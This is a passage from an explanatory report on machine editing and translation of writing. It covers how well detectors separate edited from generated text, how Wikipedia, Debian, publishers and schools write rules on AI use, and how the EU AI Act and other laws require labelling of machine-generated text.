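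MixDetect is better at finding edits than at judging their size. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. Its estimates of Q correlated with the true values at 0.88, compared with 0.64 for M. It also can't mark deleted words, even when the deletion changes the meaning. If a program removes "perhaps" from a student's conclusion, as in the essay on self-driving cars, MixDetect won't show the change.

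Bao and colleagues also compared human and machine revision of the same 86 pieces of argumentative writing. First drafts and human-revised second drafts both scored about 0.011 on average, while machine-edited versions averaged 0.594. MixDetect therefore responds to machine wording rather than to revision itself, as its developers intended.

A student who pays an editor and a student who uses a free program could receive much the same help, but only the second would be likely to get a high score. Across all the manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues, professional editing changed the flag rates of 12 of the 13 detectors by less than six percentage points. None of those was a commercial detector or a degree score, but the results for human revisions in MixDetect's test suggest the same.

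### Separating edited text from generated text

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that machine-edited text does not lie halfway between human and generated text in the features of style they measured. They compared about 45,000 human and fully generated texts with 273,420 machine-edited ones, using 14 simple features such as sentence length and punctuation.

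Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and used words more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made word use a little less even. It mainly lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of", a feature that had helped little in recognising generated text. A detector trained to recognise generated text may therefore rely on the wrong features when it assesses an edited essay.

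Shan and colleagues then compared a classifier that used only the 14 features with a version of EditLens. The figures below are AUCs, which give the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Texts to tell apart | Style features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and fully generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
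| Edited and fully generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Edited and human | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Style alone makes it easy to tell edited text from generated text, but much harder to tell edited text from human text. This is encouraging for a policy that allows editing and forbids only fully generated work, because simple features can often make the distinction it needs. A policy that forbids all machine editing depends on the harder distinction, which EditLens made much better than the style features did.

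But most of the edits were much heavier than proofreading. Shan and colleagues asked for edit ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%, where the ratio is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The expert corrections in Uluslu and colleagues' study changed only about 13% of the words, so ordinary proofreading should be harder to tell from human writing than these figures suggest. Also, only three models, all openly available, did the editing. Some newer models are harder to detect even when they write the whole text. The style features separated GPT-5.4-mini's generated texts from human ones with only 79% accuracy.

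Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, try to identify the kind of collaboration. Their detector, RACE, sorts texts into four classes according to who created a text and who edited it:

| Class | Creator | Editor | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Person | None, or a person | 99.0% |
| Machine-polished | Person | Machine | 83.6% |
| Machine-generated | Machine | None, or a machine | 74.2% |
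| "Humanised" | Machine | Changes meant to hide the machine's style | 75.4% |

The percentages apply when the threshold for each class wrongly admits 1% of the texts from the other classes. Li and colleagues want to separate the two mixed classes because academic rules often allow polishing without disclosure but forbid disguising generated text.

RACE looks at how a text is organised as well as how it is worded. It splits the text into clauses and identifies how they relate, such as whether one gives a cause, adds detail or attributes a claim to a source. In the texts Li and colleagues studied, people more often attributed claims and placed events in time, while language models more often elaborated on what they had just written. These habits mostly survived editing. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same mix of relations, human texts scored 0.92 against their machine-polished versions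 and 0.84 against generated texts.

The idea behind RACE suits policies that permit polishing, but the tool isn't ready to enforce them. Its results come from a single collection of texts, and they get much worse on kinds of writing that were missing from its training. The average share of texts correctly identified fell from 83% in the main test to 76% for scientific papers, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing. Li and colleagues advise against acting on its output without further human checks.

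### Machine-translated writing

There is very little direct evidence on translation. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* mentions students who translate their own work but tests no translations, and Quaremba and colleagues list translation among the important tasks they left out.

The clearest test, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), is now more than three years old. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and another in one of seven other languages, such as Czech, Spanish or Latvian. They translated the non-English texts into English with DeepL or Google Translate and ran everything through 14 detectors. The detectors clearly classified the text as human-written in 94% of the tests on texts written in English, but in only 69% of the tests on the translations.

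The other 31% were not all flags. They include uncertain verdicts and verdicts of "probably human", and when the researchers gave half a point for a partly correct answer, the translations scored 77%. The detectors also differed greatly:

| Detector | English originals judged clearly human, of 9 | Translations judged clearly human, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 9 | 9 |
| Compilatio | 8 | 9 |
| Crossplag | 9 | 6 |
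| ZeroGPT | 9 | 5 |
| GPTZero | 6 | 3 |
| Check For AI | 9 | 0 |

With nine texts per group, one text changes a detector's result by 11 percentage points. The originals and the translations were also different texts, so some of the gap may come from their content. The companies have since replaced these detectors, and translation has moved largely to language models, whose wording may look more like a chatbot's. The test is a good reason to worry about translated writing, but it can't be used to estimate today's flag rates.

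*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes three cases in which detectors flagged articles whose contributors had openly recorded that they were translating, including pages on Portuguese history and on legal cases in Ghana. One contributor to the Italian Wikipedia had created 57 articles that Binoculars flagged and GPTZero did not, and had noted that they were translations from the French Wikipedia. These cases confirm that detectors can flag translations and can disagree about them, but they don't show how often this happens.

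The newer degree scores may not help much with translated writing. MixDetect's training labels start from the words that an original and its edited version share, and a translation shares hardly any words with its source.

A university that tests a detector on its students' older work could include essays written in other languages and translated with the tools students now use. Until someone publishes a larger test of this kind, a flag on a text that the writer says is translated is very weak evidence that a machine did more than translate it.

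### Whose ideas, and whether the help was allowed

Even an accurate degree score describes only the wording. In Thai and colleagues' tests, a single machine edit raised the score of a human text by an average of 0.38, while an expert's edits lowered the score of a machine text by an average of 0.33, with wide variation. A score near the middle could therefore belong to a student's essay that a program had rewritten or to a chatbot's essay that a student had reworked.

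RACE is meant to separate those two cases, but it relies on organisation, which is only a rough guide to whose ideas a text contains. RACE might well class a memo that a program wrote from a manager's notes as a machine's creation, and a novel that a person wrote from a chatbot's plot as fully human. *Who Wrote This?* similarly distinguishes three tasks: judging how machine-like the wording is, tracing how the text came about, and vouching for a named writer and the circumstances of writing. A detector that succeeds at the first may still fail at the others.

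Whether the help was allowed depends on facts outside the text, such as what the examiner is marking. One student may have permission to use a correction tool because of dyslexia while a classmate in the same exam does not, and if both use it, a detector could give their essays identical scores.

A school could try to avoid the problem by making the score the rule, such as by accepting any text that scores below 0.3. Students would then have to obey a limit that they can't see while they write. They know what they asked a program to do, but the Arabic results show that ten models given the same instruction can change a text by very different amounts and be flagged at very different rates.

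## Writing the rule: what to permit, what to disclose and what to forbid

A rule that writers can follow has to name acts, such as correcting, translating or composing, and not a detector's score. Institutions have tried four designs, each with different costs:

| Design | What it prevents | Who bears the cost | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban on language models | Generated essays and invented facts, but also harmless corrections | People who need help with wording, if they obey | Proof of any machine use is enough, but proof is hard to get |
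| Permission by type of use | Machine-written content, while correction or translation stays legal | Whoever must decide where correction ends | Compare the text with the writer's own earlier version |
| Permission with disclosure | Hidden use | Honest users, if readers think less of them | Mostly trust |
| Rules on the result alone | False claims, bad code and invented sources, whoever wrote them | Reviewers, who must check everything | Check the text itself |

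The last design fails wherever a text serves as evidence of a person's skill, because a generated essay can be accurate without showing that the person has the skill. Real rules often combine several designs. Wikipedia is a useful example because volunteers write its rules in public and each language edition sets its own.

### English Wikipedia's rule of March 2026

English Wikipedia's first guideline on machine-generated text was narrow. Willison (2025) quotes the version of 24 November 2025, which told editors not to use language models to generate new articles "from scratch". It did not forbid editors from having a model write half of an existing article.

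Within four months, reports about language models were overwhelming the volunteers who handle complaints, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the stricter guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can disrupt Wikipedia on a much larger scale than any human editor, even one using a language model.

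Editors accepted the new guideline on 20 March 2026. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2, citing 404 Media. Adair gives no tally but counts "more than 40 editors" in the discussion, which is consistent with 42 votes. The voters were a small group of active volunteers on a very large site.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models forbids editors from using a model to "generate or rewrite article content", except for copyediting and translation. Because it is a guideline, editors should generally follow it, but other exceptions are possible.

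The copyediting exception originally let editors ask a model for "refinements" to their own writing. A week after the vote, the wording had become "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The new wording is stricter, since almost any rewrite could pass as a refinement. In both versions, a person must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own.

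Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the site's norms but isn't binding, separates copyediting from rewriting more exactly. Basic copyediting covers typography, spelling, punctuation, capital letters, contractions and simple formatting. An editor may also occasionally cut a redundant phrase or split an overlong sentence. Anything that requires "fundamental rephrasing" counts as rewriting. By that standard, Version A of the student's laboratory report, where the program changed three words, is a copyedit, and Version C, where it replaced most of them, is not. Oddly, the list doesn't mention grammar, even though the same page lets second-language speakers check their grammar with a model when they write comments to other editors. For proofreading, the page recommends a word processor or a dedicated grammar checker over a chatbot, which is good advice given how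 much more the chatbot changed in Uluslu and colleagues' tests.

Wikipedia editors who use an LLM to translate articles from other language editions must follow its guideline on LLM-assisted translation. They need enough skill in both languages to confirm that the translation is accurate. They must also remove anything the model invented and check that the text reflects the original article's sources fairly. Editors must assume that any online translation tool includes a language model unless they have confirmed otherwise, which avoids the problem of sorting tools into categories that overlap. For example, translation guidance from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, defines automation, machine translation and generative AI separately, but many machine translation programs are now language models and fit both of the last two definitions.

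The translation guideline depends on who is competent to check the text. In another case, Wikipedia's editors judged translators only by their results. Translators working with the organisation OKA had added articles with factual errors, missing citations and references to unrelated sources. According to Slashdot's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' To Wikipedia Articles*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting, editors decided to restrict only the translators who made multiple errors.

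### Removing a text and punishing a person

English Wikipedia's editors need less evidence to remove a text than to punish whoever added it. They can remove it if they are certain or nearly certain that a machine wrote it, without finding a specific mistake. Anyone who wants the text back has to show that it complies with the site's policies. The information page justifies this on the grounds that checking takes time and that there is an informal understanding that contributors put real effort into what they submit.

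The same reasoning applied in the earlier example of the company with 1,000 security reports, where a report's origin helped staff decide what to read first. Wikipedia goes further because it can delete the text unread, so some accurate paragraphs will disappear. A defender of this policy could answer that a volunteer may need an hour to check the references on a page that a model produced in seconds.

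The guideline requires "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs" to punish an editor, because some people write like language models. Under the guideline, editors should consider whether the text meets the content policies and look at the person's other recent edits.

If someone has a history of using AI, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a whole series of that person's contributions without reviewing each one. At least one of these conditions must hold:

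- the editor is under a block for AI use
- the editor is inactive, with no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days
- the editor has admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up
- other editors have agreed to the removal at a public noticeboard

The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that are very likely machine-generated. Anyone may restore removed text if they check it against its sources, fix it where necessary and take responsibility for it. This is a good appeal route because a volunteer can check whether the sources support a paragraph even if nobody can prove who wrote it.

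These safeguards don't prevent every dispute. In a post titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding machine-written text to an article, and having formal complaints rejected. This is one side of an unresolved case, but it shows that a writer's reputation may not recover even if their text is restored.

Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. Retyping the text avoids the warning, but newcomers who didn't know the rule learn about it before they publish.

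### German, Spanish and smaller Wikipedias

A month before the English decision, German-language Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 for what Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) calls a complete ban on texts "generated or edited" with language models. The ban still allows editors to use AI to find errors, and to post machine translations after carefully checking the text and its references. An editor who fixes spelling with a chatbot, or checks a machine translation line by line, can therefore satisfy both the German and English rules.

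The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026) reports that the German ban differs in covering discussion pages as well as articles, which even some of its supporters thought excessive. The ban also prohibits editors from citing outside texts that are recognisably machine-generated. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but only on very clear evidence.

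Supporters of the ban wanted "By humans, for humans" to serve as a mark of quality, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. They also argued that language models still invent facts, but the first reason would hold even if they stopped. If readers value an encyclopedia because people wrote it, they lose something even when a machine-written article is flawless, and a rule that judges only the finished text can't prevent that.

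Opponents replied that the quality of the result should count, and that nobody had reliable criteria for proving a violation. They also wanted a two-thirds majority for such a large change. The ban received 65.8% of the votes and would have reached two-thirds if three opponents had switched sides.

Spanish Wikipedia is stricter. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* reports that it forbids language models entirely, even for refining text or translation. Editors therefore don't have to argue about where copyediting ends, but a bilingual editor who translates an English article with a model breaks the rule even after correcting every error.

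Small Wikipedia editions have more to gain from machine help but fewer people to check it, and a rule that depends on competent reviewers can't work in editions that have none. Korean Wikipedia has used WikiVault, a tool for translating and drafting articles with AI, since April 2025, and Wikimedia Deutschland describes it as very popular there. A contributor to the edition in Kannada, a language of southern India, called AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but stressed how long fact-checking takes. The Greenlandic edition, which had almost no native speakers to check articles, has closed.

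### Debian's vote on eight proposals

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers maintain. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals about language models, and the ballot happened to include versions of all four designs. Voters ranked the proposals, and the winner was the one that beat each of the others in a head-to-head count. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) publishes the texts and every count:

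| Design | Debian's version | Votes against the winning proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | No contributions written with the help of language models | 115 to 287 |
| Permission by type of use | Contributors may research and analyse with AI but not submit its output | 139 to 251 |
| Permission with disclosure | AI-written work allowed if contributors declare significant use, among other conditions | 148 to 203 |
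| Rules on the result | The same standards for all work, with disclosure encouraged but optional | Winner |

The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract. It didn't get even a simple majority, since 144 voters preferred it to adopting none of the proposals and 257 preferred adopting none.

The winning proposal still requires contributors to understand, review and test what they submit, and makes them responsible for its quality and legal status. Anyone planning a large automated change should also discuss it with the project first, so the rule covers harm from sheer volume too.

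Its opponents had objections that would remain even if the code were better. Besides accuracy, the ban's sponsors worried about the unclear copyright status of machine output and about AI companies whose data-gathering programs had overloaded Debian's websites. They also feared that newcomers who rely on a model never learn enough to replace the experienced volunteers who leave. A related objection, in the proposal to forbid only AI output, was that the person who generates the work saves time while others do the extra checking. The ban's sponsors admitted that it would be difficult to enforce and called their text "a statement of intent" for a community they trusted to follow it. That defence is reasonable among colleagues who know one another, but much weaker in a large course where a student's grade depends on who gets caught.

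Debian's choice suits its work because reviewers can run a program and contributors have a reputation in the project to lose. A history teacher has no equivalent test for whether a student understands an essay. Other software projects have decided differently. The sponsors of a ban at Debian drew on a policy from Gentoo, another operating system, and on a decision by the image viewer Loupe to stop accepting AI contributions.

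### Journals, a conference and a bookseller

Scientific publishing has largely moved from bans towards disclosure. *Science* refused text from ChatGPT in January 2023 but began to allow it that November if authors declared it. As heise online points out, many reputable journals now permit language models and disclose their use, so German Wikipedia's ban on machine-written sources is hard to apply to the scientific literature.

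Publishers have often exempted language help from declaration, but they define it broadly. By 2024 Springer Nature's journals let authors use "AI assisted copy editing" without declaring it, and the term covered changes to readability and style as well as corrections of errors. Much of what Wikipedia calls rewriting would fit that definition, but Wikipedia has to keep every sentence tied to its cited source, whereas a journal's main concern is whether the research is sound.

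A short ban can easily cause confusion. The 2023 call for papers for ICML, a machine learning conference, prohibited text generated by a language model, except as part of an experiment. Authors asked whether the ban covered grammar tools, and the organisers explained that authors could still use models to edit or polish their own writing.

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, introduced a distinction between "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" books in September 2023. Authors had to declare the first kind to Amazon but not the second. What mattered was who created the actual text:

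| What the author did | Category under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| Wrote a novel and had a program correct it | AI-assisted |
| Took a plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence | AI-assisted |
| Had a program write chapters, then revised them heavily | AI-generated |
| Wrote a novel in Spanish and had a program translate it | AI-generated |

The last row puts a novelist's own story, translated by a program, in the same category as a book written from a one-line instruction. This is defensible for a bookseller, because a buyer of the English edition will read words a program chose. A school that borrowed the same two categories would treat a student's translated essay as if a chatbot had invented it. Publishers revise these rules often, so an author should check the current text before submitting.

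### What disclosure costs honest writers

Readers may hold disclosure against the writer, even though it looks like a fair compromise. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't mention it. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed them. So disclosing is the better choice only for writers who expect to be caught.

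This creates a problem for a rule that makes people declare every correction. In a hypothetical course of 200 students, 140 use a grammar tool and declare it, 50 use nothing, and 10 hand in generated essays without declaring them. None of the 140 declared essays is fraudulent, but 10 of the 60 undeclared ones are. A marker who treats a declaration as a warning sign will suspect the wrong students. If the 10 cheats declare "grammar only" instead, they make up about 7% of those who declare, and the marker still can't tell which they are.

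Such a rule also covers people who don't realise it applies to them. According to one of Debian's unsuccessful proposals, contributors may use automatic code completion without realising that it relies on generative AI. Students may make the same mistake when a word processor suggests the end of a sentence. Those who read the rule carefully would declare using it, and the rest would break the rule by accident.

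An institution can avoid most of these problems by asking for less disclosure. It can require disclosure only when a program supplied content or translated the whole text, which readers need to know. It can also send the declaration to an office or an editor and withhold it from the marker. Amazon's rule worked somewhat like this, since authors made the declaration to the company. But readers who care how a book was made learn nothing from a private declaration.

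English Wikipedia takes a middle course by asking editors, on an information page, to disclose language model use in the short summary attached to each edit. Other volunteers then know what to check, though ordinary readers will rarely see the summary. But if an editor admits using AI and consents to a clean-up, volunteers may remove that editor's past work without review. Editors who see this happen to a colleague have a reason not to disclose their own use.

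### "I only used it for grammar"

A good argument for banning all machine wording, without exception, is that once a rule permits grammar correction, any student with a flagged essay can claim to have used a program only for that. If a detector rarely flags human writing, its flag is strong evidence of a breach under a total ban, but permitted use may explain the same flag under a rule that allows some machine wording.

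An institution can narrow the exception by asking for proof. A student who corrected an essay can hand in the uncorrected version, and comparing the two will show whether the student's claim is true.

A determined cheat can fake a saved draft by having a chatbot write the essay and then a clumsy "first draft" with mistakes in it. So a saved draft does more to protect honest students than to expose dishonest ones. Dated versions and a conversation about the essay are harder to fake.

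The excuse also doesn't justify faults in the content. A Wikipedia editor who adds an invented reference has broken the rules whether a program wrote the sentence or only corrected its punctuation, and a Debian contributor is likewise responsible for a security hole. Holding people responsible for content doesn't help a teacher with an accurate, well-argued essay that the student didn't write.

Under a ban, the excuse becomes "I didn't use anything", and a student who ran a spellcheck has a reason to tell the same lie as one who generated the whole essay. If the school then relies on a detector, the students who obeyed the ban are subject to it too. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, studied 3,789 Reddit posts from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Posts that mentioned detectors were 13 percentage points more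 likely than others to express negative emotion, and in student communities the difference was 19 points. Only 204 posts came from those communities, and people may be most likely to write about detectors after an accusation, so the figures can't show that detectors caused the distress. But they suggest that students find enforcement harder than teachers do.

A complete ban is still the best rule in some settings. In a supervised language exam, the examiner can switch the tools off, so the school doesn't have to rely on a detector or on students' honesty. A ban is harder to justify when students write at home, where the school can't block the tools and the ban mostly disadvantages those who follow it.

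### A model rule and five cases

Vague rules leave teachers to decide each case. Gaba and De Cristofaro cite an analysis of 24 academic integrity policies that found large inconsistencies in how the policies defined permitted AI use. The following rule, for a history essay that students write at home, sets permissions by type of use and requires disclosure only for translation.

1. This essay tests your argument and your use of evidence, so both must be your own.
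2. You may use any program to correct spelling, grammar and punctuation. You don't need to declare it.
3. You may dictate your essay and have a program remove repetitions and false starts. You don't need to declare this either.
4. You may have a program translate an essay that you wrote in another language, if you declare it and hand in the original.
5. You may ask a program to criticise your draft, but you must write any changes yourself.
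6. You may not hand in passages that a program composed from a question, notes or an outline, or that it rewrote beyond what lines 2 to 4 allow.
7. You are responsible for every claim, quotation and source, whatever tools you used.
8. Keep the version you had before any correction or translation until you receive your mark.
9. If a disability means you need other help, agree it with the disability office first. The office will not tell the marker.
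10. Nobody will find that you broke this rule from a detector's score or your writing style alone.

Here is how it applies to five essays:

| Essay | Result | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own essay, with grammar corrected | Allowed | None |
| Student's own essay, translated by a program | Allowed, with the original | Yes |
| Student's outline, expanded by a program | Forbidden | Declaring it doesn't help |
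| Essay generated from the question | Forbidden | Declaring it doesn't help |
| Disabled student's dictation, cleaned up by a program | Allowed | None |

A chatbot may over-correct a student's essay without the student noticing. A teacher who finds this should mark the earlier version and treat the over-correction as misconduct only if there is other evidence that the student meant to break the rule.

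A Spanish course would forbid translation, because line 1 would name the language as what is being tested. In the history course, if no one at the school can read the original, the school can ask the student to talk through the argument.

The expanded outline is the hardest of the five to judge. If a student writes eight detailed points and a program turns them into paragraphs, most of the ideas may be the student's. But the essay is also supposed to show how one point supports the next, and the marker can't tell from the finished text whether the student worked that out. A teacher who cares only about the ideas could allow the expansion and mark the outline. An employer could drop the restriction for a routine memo, as long as the manager who supplied the facts checks the result.

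Line 3 covers a student who dictates because typing is painful, but not one who types by eye movement with a system like SpeakFaster, which builds whole sentences from the first letters of their words. Line 6 might forbid using such a system if read literally. Line 9 is meant for these students, and the disability office should settle the matter before the course begins so that they don't have to defend how they write after being flagged.

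## Labelling laws and their exemptions for editing

A school or journal can choose its own disclosure rule, but a publisher in the European Union must also follow Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article puts duties on providers and deployers of AI systems. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally, as a newspaper or town council might.

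People who use a chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so Article 50 doesn't require the tenant to label a translated letter or a student to label an essay. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a deployer. If an employee uses the system at work, the duty falls on the employer.

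### The provider's duty to mark text

EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of the article. Paragraph 2 covers systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format" and that people can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The mark doesn't have to be visible to readers, and could be a watermark in the choice of words or a label in the file's metadata. Providers must also offer people who may come across the text a way to check for the mark.

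The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider doesn't have to use a method that nobody has developed yet. This limit matters for text because a watermark needs some freedom in the choice of words.

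The Commission excludes three kinds of output from the duty: very short outputs, such as single words and image captions; output that only other machines will read; and source code, including comments that form part of the code. A program written by a coding agent therefore needs no mark, though a separate user manual by the same agent probably does. Adding human writing doesn't remove the duty, because text that is partly human can still count as generated or manipulated.

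### The exemption for editing

The marking duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system either performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer" or its meaning.

The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes further if it changes the content in a material way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines give these examples for text:

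| What the program does | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar or spelling | No |
| Polishes wording slightly, leaving substance, meaning, style and message alone | No |
| Translates a text | No |
| Transcribes a conversation | No |
| Turns a disabled person's own input into speech or text, without altering its meaning | No |
| Summarises a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text so that its style, structure and meaning change | Yes |

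The fifth row would probably cover the eye-typing system SpeakFaster, because the user approves every sentence.

A chatbot can do everything in the table, so it matters whether the exemption applies to whole products or to single tasks. *Recital 133*, part of the Act's introductory explanations, exempts systems "performing primarily an assistive function". That wording would exempt a grammar checker but not a general chatbot, even when the chatbot only moved a comma. However, the phrase "to the extent" in the article itself suggests that the exemption applies to single tasks, and the Commission reads it that way. So a chatbot's maker must mark a new essay but doesn't have to mark a minor correction.

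This is fair to writers, but the provider has to work out which edits were minor. In tests by Uluslu and colleagues, a chatbot given a plain request to fix grammar often replaced phrasing as well. A cautious provider may prefer to mark everything, and Article 50 doesn't forbid that. So if a student's essay carries a mark, the program may have only corrected it. An essay without a mark could have lost its hidden data when someone copied the words into a new file.

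### Two readings of "substantially alter"

Lawyers can read the second exemption as requiring a system to keep both the words and the meaning of its input largely intact, or only the meaning. A translation program replaces every word but is supposed to keep the meaning, so it can qualify only under the second reading, and only if its translation is faithful. The Commission's list treats translation as exempt, which fits that reading.

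The Commission's treatment of paraphrase fits the first reading better. A program might turn the tenant's plain complaint into formal prose while keeping every fact. Under the Commission's general definition, a material change of style alone goes beyond standard editing. But its example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning" together. The general definition probably prevails, so the formal letter would need a mark while a translation of the same letter would not. The Commission says that such questions need case-by-case assessment.

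*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) concludes that the exemption doesn't cover automated fact-checking, because a program that rules a claim true or false does more than help an editor present the text. The Commission's definition seems to support this, since a verdict on a claim is new content. The paper also argues that nobody can feasibly track the origin of a text that editors and a program revise repeatedly. The Commission doesn't ask providers to keep a full history of a text's changes, which removes part of the difficulty, but it leaves open whether several minor edits can add up to a substantial one.

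The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer, so a provider that relies on the translation example is relying on the Commission's opinion.

### The publisher's duty to tell readers

Paragraph 4 is about labels that people can see. A deployer must disclose that a machine generated or manipulated a text if the text passes three tests:

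- The deployer publishes it, which means that a fairly large and open group of people can read it. Private letters and a company's internal network don't count.
- It is meant to inform them, by communicating facts, knowledge or opinions.
- It concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services, health, consumer safety or the environment.

A weather office's generated storm warning passes all three tests, and so does a generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. A generated fantasy novel doesn't. Ordinary advertising copy doesn't either, unless it makes claims about subjects like health or safety. Readers must be able to notice the label without a special tool when they first see the text, so a publisher can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

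Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's strict interpretation of review, the reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spellcheck, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

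The Commission lists academic peer review as an example of human review. A scientific article could therefore contain generated paragraphs without needing a label under Article 50, provided that its reviewers actually examined it and someone took responsibility for publishing it. The journal may still require disclosure under its own rules.

### A press release, a public notice and a news item

Suppose a water company's staff write a press release about brown tap water and use a program to correct the grammar. The program's provider doesn't have to mark the result. Whether the company has to label it is less obvious, because the release concerns public health and paragraph 4 has no separate exemption for standard editing. In practice the exemption for human review should cover it, since staff who know the subject have checked the facts and the company is responsible for publishing the release.

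The Commission treats the review as void if a program makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Correcting a verb ending at that stage is harmless, but if the program also turns "the colour may come from repair work" into "the colour comes from repair work", it has changed a claim, and someone needs to review the release again.

A town council might tell residents to boil their water and use a program to translate the notice into Ukrainian. Translation is on the Commission's exempt list, so the program's provider has no duty to mark the output. But the council may still have to label the notice. In one of the Commission's examples, a translated article needs no label because a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need one.

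If a colleague who reads Ukrainian compares the notice with the original and the council takes responsibility for it, no label is necessary. If nobody at the council can read Ukrainian, an official who signs the translation has hardly examined its substance, and the council should label it. A label would satisfy Article 50, but residents couldn't tell from it whether the boiling time is right. The American health-care rule is stricter. It requires a qualified human translator to review critical text, and a label can't replace that review.

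In the last case, a newspaper has a chatbot write a report on a council meeting from the minutes. The chatbot's provider must mark the text, because the program composed it. The newspaper's editor then checks the names, votes and quotations against the minutes and has the authority to reject the piece. Because of this review and the publisher's legal responsibility, the report can appear without a visible label, though it may still carry the provider's hidden mark. The newspaper has to label the report if the editor only fixes the commas, or if a program shortens it after the editor's check and nobody reviews the shorter version.

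### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July to simplify the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. That period has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The same regulation postponed many rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so a publisher could wrongly think the labelling duties are also on hold.

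Publishers had no extra time to comply. They don't need to label texts they published before 2 August 2026, but they do need to label a text generated in July and published in September, unless the exemption for human review applies.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a publisher with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone may complain to them.

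A voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed it as adequate. Authorities will mainly check whether organisations that signed the code are following it. Organisations that have not signed must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code is still not conclusive evidence of compliance.

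### China, India and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, sound and video. If a writing or conversation service might confuse the public, its provider must put a visible notice in or around the text. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's data, and people who post generated content must declare it. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but then becomes responsible for labelling it.

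The Chinese measures contain no general exemption for correction or translation. They also require much more of platforms than Article 50 does. A Chinese platform that finds traces of machine generation in an undeclared post must label it as suspected generated content. A post that was only machine-translated could therefore be publicly labelled based on a platform's guess. A European platform that only hosts other people's texts is not a deployer, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve existing marks.

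The labelling laws in India and California do not cover ordinary text. India's rules of February 2026 define synthetic content as audio, visual or audiovisual material that seems real. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio. Lawmakers delayed its start from January to August 2026.

| Law | Does it cover text? | Is routine correction or translation exempt? |
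|---|---|---|
| EU, provider's mark | Yes | Yes, according to the Commission |
| EU, publisher's label | Only text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Not as such, but human review removes the duty |
| China | Yes | No general exemption |
| India | No | Yes, for the audio and visual material it covers, if the substance stays the same |
| California | No | The question doesn't arise for text |

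### Loopholes or sensible limits

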